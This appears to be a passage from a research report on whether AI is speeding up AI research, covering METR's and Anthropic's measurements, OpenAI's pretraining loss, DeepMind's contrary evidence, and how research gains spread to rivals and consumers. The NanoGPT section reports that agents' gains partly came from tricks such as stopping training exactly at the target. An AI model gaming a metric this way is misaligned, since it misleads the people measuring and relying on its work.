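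The wording of the 2026 poll should have excluded Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys base their answers on the tasks they now do with AI. In METR's own survey, the multiplier for value was about half to two thirds of the multiplier for speed. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, working four times as fast would produce 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value, which is consistent with Kwa's estimate from lines of code.

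Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, read literally, the fourfold figure means Anthropic gains as much from its AI as it would if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now. By the 0.55 rule, its research would then be 2.1 times as fast. But in the system card for Mythos Preview, where it reported the poll, Anthropic describes the effect of AI on the pace of its progress as "well short of" a doubling. Either the fourfold figure is too high or labour matters less than the rule assumes. Anthropic has said that the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower than fourfold.

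Surveys of individuals can also miss gains. If agents carry out a project that no researcher would have started, researchers may not count it when they estimate their own productivity. This omission will matter more as agents do more research by themselves.

### Testing AI on research itself

Researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try next, and coding speed is a poor measure of how well AI can make those decisions. Anthropic tested this ability using records of its researchers' work with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only what had happened up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's proposed next step was better than the researcher's.

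Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But the sample included only moments when the researcher had made a mistake. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure also holds for Mythos Preview, the model would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions resembled the mistakes. The comparison is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they have better judgement than people.

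Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole project on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined working hours and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and their method did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those in Anthropic's products.

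In a third test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training.

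METR (2026) gave agents a harder starting point. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight chips as quickly as possible. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. METR reports that AI agents had made four of the recent improvements by then.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people are the better choice. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each change to calculate that people need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each further improvement of 1 per cent. An agent that makes training 1 per cent faster before its progress stalls therefore has a horizon of about $2,500.

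METR ran six models on the contest and spent up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes that produced roughly 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping the training exactly when it reached the target.

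Over the whole contest, people had put in work worth about $250,000, so even the longest horizon was small by comparison. But the horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1 per cent improvement cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR also thinks its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the agents' costs. The human contributors spent little on chips, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Compute may be a bottleneck at a lab, where testing an idea on a large model can cost millions.

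The gap between 52 times and 1.5 per cent shows that a speed-up on unoptimised code is a poor guide to research at the frontier, where people have already found the easy improvements. However, METR tested agents working alone, while the surveys mostly concern people working with AI. People and AI together could achieve much more than either alone. METR says an experiment comparing people with and without AI on such a problem would be very informative, but hard to organise.

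The models in the July test are also no longer the newest. The Decoder notes that METR did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, on which METR's agents spent much of their money.

### Gains inside one organisation

All these studies measure what AI does for the people or organisation using it, so they can help estimate the size of the loop but not the externality. Even METR's trials, in which developers worked on software that anyone could use, measured only the developers' time.

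METR estimates from the NanoGPT records that an original improvement took about eight times as much work per 1 per cent of speed-up as one that contributors copied or adapted from elsewhere. A rival that learns of a method through a leak might therefore avoid most of the work of finding it. But the estimate relies on an AI model's guesses about how long people worked, and early improvements to a slow program are easier whether or not they are original. The estimate also doesn't show how often labs learn each other's methods.

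### An experiment with researchers and compute

Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute. For example, a lab could divide similar teams into four groups: one with its usual staff and chips, one with more staff, one with more chips, and one with more of both. After a few months, the lab would compare how much each group had improved the efficiency of its algorithms. If extra staff helped only the teams that also got extra chips, a shortage of chips would limit how much AI researchers could contribute.

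The differences between the groups would have to be large to show how easily labour can substitute for compute. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by 33 per cent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by 41 per cent if it is 1. A lab could hardly tell these apart with noisy results from a few dozen teams. Multiplying labour by ten would raise effort to 1.8 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.5, and to 3.2 times if it is 1.

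A lab could give a team ten times as many AI agents more easily than ten times as many people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment as a cheaper substitute for human labour. This would also be closer to what happens when a lab automates its research, though agents may need to run more experiments than people do, as they did on NanoGPT.

To measure the response that drives the feedback loop, the lab would also have to vary which model each team uses. Comparing successive models might not be enough, because they may be only one capability point apart. The lab would then have to distinguish a 15 per cent rise in research effort, the threshold for self-sustaining progress, from the earlier estimate of 9 per cent. METR's interval for the 47 new developers was 24 percentage points wide, far too wide to separate them. If the models were five points apart, the lab would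 only have to distinguish a doubling of research effort from a rise of about 54 per cent.

Teams in the same company also talk to each other. If a team with extra chips finds a better method and tells the others, all the teams improve and the experiment understates the value of the chips. To prevent this, the lab would have to keep each team's results from the others for months, which could slow down its research.

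The easiest alternative that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A lab could do this in an afternoon, but the managers would have to tell a gain of 33 per cent from one of 41 per cent. Developers in METR's 2025 trial were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how AI had affected their speed on work they had just done.

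## Company records and outside assessments of faster AI progress

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that AI's help with research is probably the main reason. Most of METR's best evidence is secret. A company's records show the pace of its whole research effort, which trials and surveys of individual workers can't measure, but the records don't separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed at the company.

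### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

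The main public measure of faster AI progress is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each AI model together, so no model has to take every test. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. If scores first rose by 8 points a year and then by 16, the ratio of the slopes would be two.

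For Anthropic, the ratio between the period since October 2025 and the 19 months before was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

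Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which the company made one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old rate. Mowshowitz adds that the latest unreleased model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks whose answers a program or a person can easily check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks after the assessment, describes METR's tests of public models, which included tasks that need more judgement. In one task, models designed new AI tests for METR, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue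 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's index could therefore rise twice as fast while models made slower progress at choosing what to research.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But it thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025, and that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

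Readers cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

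### What a doubled pace implies

The pace of AI progress can double without progress sustaining its own acceleration. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a constant loop gain *G* below one eventually makes capability grow 1/(1 − *G*) times as fast as it would without the loop, provided that staff and compute keep growing at their old rates. A loop gain of 0.5 would therefore double the pace. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to loop gains from 0.23 to 0.67. If AI caused only 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the loop gain would be about 0.42.

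This calculation could be wrong in either direction. It assumes the loop has taken full effect, but after only a year, a lab with a much stronger loop might still be speeding up. The earlier period also included some help from AI, so the comparison understates the loop's total contribution. The calculation could instead be too high if coding agents gave research one large boost and the pace falls back as ideas get harder to find.

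In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If each originally supplied half of the growth in capability, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. If methods originally supplied two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

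Finding those methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two have equal weight and compute for experiments is unchanged, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates the necessary gain at four to nine times, or about ten times after allowing for several months in which faster research used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

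The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic's other figures also fit a doubled pace less well. By Cotra's rules, and ignoring the growing difficulty of ideas, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would raise the overall pace by 50 per cent, and the 2.5-fold gain that Kwa inferred from records of code would raise it by only 29 per cent. Unless researchers' gains grew very quickly after the spring, either labour matters more than Cotra assumes or something besides AI contributed to the doubling.

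### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated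 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence about whether AI had already doubled the pace of progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was also preparing what could be the largest share offering ever. Anthropic therefore had a reason to impress investors,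 though it also had a reason not to alarm regulators.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of record on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Models learn to do this during pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning for most language models. A model's loss, which the paper calls log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

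GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the logarithms are natural, the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving an internal model out of the fit. OpenAI had tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of their training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI expects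 further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of GPT-5.2 was little better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models still became far more useful in that time, mainly because the company taught them after pretraining to reason step by step before answering. Such reasoning doesn't lower the loss, so the record leaves out most of that period's progress. Some of the sudden improvement in 2026 may have come simply because OpenAI focused on pretraining again.

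A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. Suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 51 per cent every time, so its top answer is always right, and its loss is 0.67. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent on three questions out of four and 40 per cent on the fourth. Its top answer is right only three quarters of the time, but its loss is lower, at 0.24.

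The measurement is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in the slow period and exaggerated the later acceleration. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Even if the curve is accurate, nobody has a reliable way to convert a fall in loss into useful work, so loss falling seven times as fast can't be compared with Anthropic's index rising twice as fast.

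### Evidence against a speed-up

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

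A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true, because if research gets harder every year, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

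The writer and futurist Ramez Naam argues against predictions of runaway progress in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a current loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2, far below the rough estimate of 0.6 by Cunningham and colleagues. Naam also argues that labs need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and that large gains in what AI produces lead to much smaller gains in actual research.

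With a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2, capability would eventually grow only 11 to 25 per cent faster than without the loop. That is compatible with DeepMind's steady index and with the lowest of METR's alternative estimates. It conflicts with METR's main conclusion that the pace has doubled, unless the doubling is temporary. Naam wrote in September, before METR and OpenAI published their figures, and the claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks wrong. The figures are weaker evidence against Naam's estimate of a weak loop, because a year of fast progress can have other causes. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the picture.

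### Do the companies differ in fact?

DeepMind may get less research help from AI than Anthropic does. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that DeepMind's models are much worse than Anthropic's at coding, machine-learning research and working as agents, and that its staff probably make poorer use of them. But the difference would be smaller if many DeepMind employees are using Anthropic's models under a deal for compute, which they might be. This comparison rests on a commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

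The choice of starting date can also make similar companies look different. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic had no such change that year, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. An evaluator who compared the past year with the 19 months before it, as METR did, would find a doubling at Anthropic but might find none at a lab that had sped up earlier. DeepMind's steady index could likewise mean that the lab sped up before the record began, or that it never sped up.

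Measured acceleration also depends on the tests used, so two labs with identical models could report different accelerations. Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal tests and shares few of them with the public index, so the two aren't directly comparable. DeepMind uses its own index. Epoch AI used four measures of capability to examine the earlier acceleration, around reasoning models. One of them, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs had not been training models for those conditions.

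### What caused the acceleration

nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic simply sped up in 2025 for the reason OpenAI had sped up in 2024. Both labs began large-scale reinforcement learning to teach their models to reason, and Anthropic did so later. Nobody credits AI agents with the first acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. If they caused the second, it is a coincidence that each lab experienced a single change of about the same size.

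METR allows for some of this, since it thinks other factors contributed at first and AI later became the main cause. But for the pace to stay roughly constant, the original causes must have faded at about the time AI's help grew. That is quite possible, because a new training method brings its largest gains early. The material Anthropic removed includes the evidence that this happened.

OpenAI's loss record gives some support to METR's side. OpenAI measures the loss before its models learn to reason, so a late start with reasoning can't directly explain why the loss began to fall faster in 2026. But more compute or OpenAI's renewed attention to pretraining could. The record doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used for each model or how many people worked on it.

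At all the leading labs, compute, staff and help from AI have grown together. Steady growth in staff and chips can't by itself explain why progress became faster, because the same growth produced the earlier pace. An explanation would need an input that started to grow faster or became more useful. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute, which matters at least as much for discovering new methods. METR may, however, have seen data on experimental compute that it could not publish.

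Even complete records might not yield a single correct figure for AI's share of an acceleration, because AI and other inputs make each other more useful. Suppose that extra experimental compute alone would raise a lab's pace from 1 to 1.2, that AI agents alone would raise it to 1.3, and that both together raise it to 1.9 because the extra compute lets the agents test all their ideas. Removing the agents would lower the pace by 0.7, which is 78 per cent of the total acceleration of 0.9. Adding the agents without the extra compute would raise it by only 0.3, or 33 per cent. Both are valid ways to measure AI's share, so anyone who claims that AI caused 80 per cent of an acceleration needs to specify which one they used.

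### Private returns without social ones

How a lab uses its own chips is fairly direct evidence of what it expects to gain from AI research help. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent, and may have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent, for example. OpenAI chose to run agents on chips it could have used for experiments or training.

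If OpenAI divides its compute efficiently, the last chip in each use is worth about the same to it. In that case, the rapid rise in the share means that the private return to running agents also rose quickly, and that better agents now have a much larger effect on total research effort. But the figure measures OpenAI's inputs rather than its output. Managers may be too optimistic about agents, or employees may use them freely because nobody charges their teams for the compute.

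Revenue also reflects private returns, though less directly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Some of this acceleration would occur even if each company's growth rate stayed constant, because the faster-growing companies make up a rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second. Revenue also includes any business that one lab takes from another.

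The company records don't show whether the social return is high or low. An index of Anthropic's models doesn't measure what customers gain beyond what they pay, and a fall in OpenAI's loss wouldn't show whether its rivals had learned the method. The published figures also leave out the labs' research costs, so they don't even give a private rate of return.

The companies' publication decisions are slightly more informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes rivals would benefit from this information, but the redactions keep them from getting it, at least through METR. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and says the company published them because shared safety measures were urgent. Neither company has estimated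 how much outsiders gain or lose.

The records are just as incomplete on possible harm. In Gan's model, how labs divide their compute between capability and safety strongly affects the danger they create for everyone. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

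## Evidence on how much of the gain reaches rivals and users

Rivals match the best AI models within months, and consumers say they value AI at many times what they pay for it. This suggests that a lab captures only part of the value of its research. Neither fact measures the leakage share, because a rival can catch up without learning anything from the leader, and customers can benefit from a product without any knowledge leaking. The 30 per cent in the two-lab example is still a guess, though some evidence bears on the true figure more directly.

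### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ask how much of a model's performance comes from techniques that only its developer has. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute from its number of parameters and the amount of training text, and compared this with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

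The regression splits each model's score into parts due to compute, release period, company and the individual model. The period part measures progress that all developers share, and the company part measures any lasting advantage specific to that company. Ten times as much compute typically raises a score of 30 per cent to about 49 per cent, so a company whose models score that much higher with the same compute counts as ten times as efficient.

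Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first part of the sample, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The differences between companies were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft about 60 times.

The evidence that comes closest to separating shared from private knowledge is on small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company techniques contributing about equally. Both mattered much less at the frontier. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and the extra compute alone can account for all of the improvement. A rival with OpenAI's methods but without its chips would probably have stayed far behind.

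Shared progress includes ideas that came from universities or that several labs found independently, so it doesn't follow that half of all discoveries leak. Company techniques may also include some leaks. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" among these techniques, which are larger models whose answers developers use to train smaller ones. If the teacher belongs to a rival, the smaller model looks very efficient because its compute excludes the teacher's, and the regression counts the copying as secret sauce.

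Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms improved the efficiency of small-scale training by a factor of less than 100 between 2012 and 2023. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute needed for a modest score fell by a factor of up to 8,000 in about two years when small developers are included. Better data and learning from larger models could explain part of this difference. Luck could also contribute, since the smallest of several hundred models to pass a threshold is an extreme case.

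The estimates also change a lot with the sample. For the 122 models from major developers, the regression coefficients imply that shared progress raised efficiency only 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. For the larger half of those models, they imply a factor of about 51. OpenAI is estimated to be about 10 times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about 9 times, but the data are also consistent with neither having an advantage.

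Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, but the study is weak evidence on how quickly one leading lab learns from another, because it treats each company's advantage as fixed. If one lab kept a method to itself for six months and everyone then adopted it, the method would show up first as an unusually good model and later as shared progress. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which became central to the industry during the period it covers.

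### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are easier to follow than most because anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days they take to reach scores that proprietary models reached earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of 8 points behind on its general capabilities index since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If doubling compute adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, closing that gap would take about 3.4 times as much compute, or methods about 3.4 times as efficient.

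Other comparisons give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer security, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, some of which use questions that developers can't see.

| What the comparison covers | Lag behind the best closed or American models | Source |
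| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models on computer security | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight models on furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models on public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
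| Open-weight models on private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data, so a follower may match the leader's score without being as capable.

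Two AI systems with similar scores can also differ greatly in usefulness. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a follower, whose spending stays fixed. If the measure of performance has a ceiling, such as 100 per cent of questions right, the follower eventually catches up. If it has no ceiling, the gap usually persists, and closes only for measures that grow extremely slowly as compute increases.

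Suppose a leader's model completes each step correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and a follower's does so 99 per cent of the time. On a test of single steps, their scores differ by less than one percentage point. On a project that requires 100 correct steps in a row, the leader succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the follower 37 per cent. AI research consists largely of long projects, so test scores may exaggerate how much of the leader's feedback loop a follower could reproduce.

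Fogelson and colleagues assume that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. This is the same as assuming complete leakage, so their result isn't evidence that leakage occurs.

Changes in the lag are more informative than its length. If a leader doubles its pace while a follower four months behind keeps its old pace, the lag grows to eight months after a year. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled after October 2025, but the best open-weight models were still only about three or four months behind in 2026, so the followers have apparently sped up too. Some of the leaders' gains may have reached them, but they could also have bought more chips or got more research help from their own AI. These lags are measured from the best released models, while METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released.

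### Copying, discovering or buying more chips

A follower can have the same lag whether it copies a method, discovers it independently, or uses no new methods and buys more compute, perhaps after waiting for chips to get cheaper.

Training compute helps identify the last of these. Suppose a leader trains a model with 100 units of compute and a follower matches it four months later. If the follower also used 100 units, it may have learned nothing from the leader. If it used only 30, it has better methods than the leader had. Regressions that hold compute constant, like the one by Mertens and colleagues, can distinguish these cases, but they can't show whether the follower copied the better methods or discovered them.

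To tell those two apart, researchers need evidence of how the knowledge spread. They can check whether a company became more productive after hiring people from another, or whether a model repeats unusual mistakes made by a rival's model.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the details of how it was trained. The release still showed other developers that the approach worked, which could have saved them from spending months on less promising ideas. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time.

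The social return to a leader's research depends heavily on whether its rival copied the discovery or made it independently. Suppose a discovery is worth $1 billion a year to users, and a rival offers the same thing three months after the leader. If the rival found it independently, the leader's research gave users three extra months of the benefit, worth $250 million. If the rival copied it and would otherwise have needed two years, the leader's research was worth $2 billion to users. An outsider who sees only the three-month lag can't tell which case applies.

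### Papers, people and answers

An advance spreads most completely when its developer publishes it. Google researchers published the design of the transformer in 2017, and developers throughout the industry now build on it. Mertens and colleagues cite it as an example of progress that everyone shares.

Leading labs now keep even basic facts about their models secret. Mertens and colleagues found the amount of training text for many open-weight models in the developers' papers, but for large proprietary models they could find only an outsider's estimates. A lab that doesn't disclose the size of its model is unlikely to publish its best training methods, but it may publish research that it considers harmless or useful for recruitment.

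Engineers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) traced AI workers' moves among more than 16,000 American companies, using 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested heavily in AI. After allowing for the number of workers, the effect was two to three times as large as for other information technology.

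Companies that were both good at AI and growing quickly might have hired more AI workers anyway. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly US states enforce contracts that forbid workers from joining a competitor. These laws affect hiring for reasons largely unrelated to any one company's productivity. California, where several leading AI labs have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce such contracts.

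Hiring also brought large gains when the workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation, but little benefit otherwise. Wang and colleagues think that such companies produce generalists, who learn both the theory of AI and how to make it work in practice. AI labs experiment constantly, so workers who leave them may take a lot of useful knowledge with them. But most of the companies in the study only use AI, and applying a model takes different knowledge from training a better one.

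Wang and colleagues also cite an older estimate by Tambe and Hitt for ordinary information technology (IT). Companies that hired experienced workers gained 20 to 30 per cent of what the workers' previous employers had earned from their own IT investment. This resembles a leakage share and is similar in size to the 30 per cent in the two-lab example, but the estimate is not for AI.

A rival that hires a lab's researchers for their knowledge has to pay them for it. Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million each in 2025. Suppose a rival pays an engineer an extra $40 million for knowledge that saves it $60 million. The rival keeps $20 million and the engineer gets $40 million, but the lab that paid for the research gets none of this. The lab may have recovered a little earlier if the engineer accepted lower pay there in order to learn. Society still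 saves $60 million, so a study that counted only the rival's profit would miss most of the spillover.

A rival can also improve its model through distillation, which means sending a better model many questions and training its own to produce similar answers. The rival pays for the answers, but at a price meant for ordinary customers. If it buys $1 million of answers and avoids $10 million of its own training and data costs, it gains $9 million it hasn't paid for. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models is partly an attempt to prevent this.

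A rival that distills the leader's model gets some of that model's abilities but doesn't learn how the leader trained it, so the rival may fall behind again when the leader's next model comes out. The distilled model can still help the rival's researchers find their own methods, which can strengthen the rival's feedback loop even if distillation reveals none of the leader's discoveries.

### What consumers gain

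Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimate in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) that American consumers were gaining $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from AI chatbots in early 2026. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

In March 2026 the researchers asked 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount shows how much users value access. Someone who gives up AI also stops paying for it, so the smallest payment they would accept measures the value of access after subtracting subscription fees.

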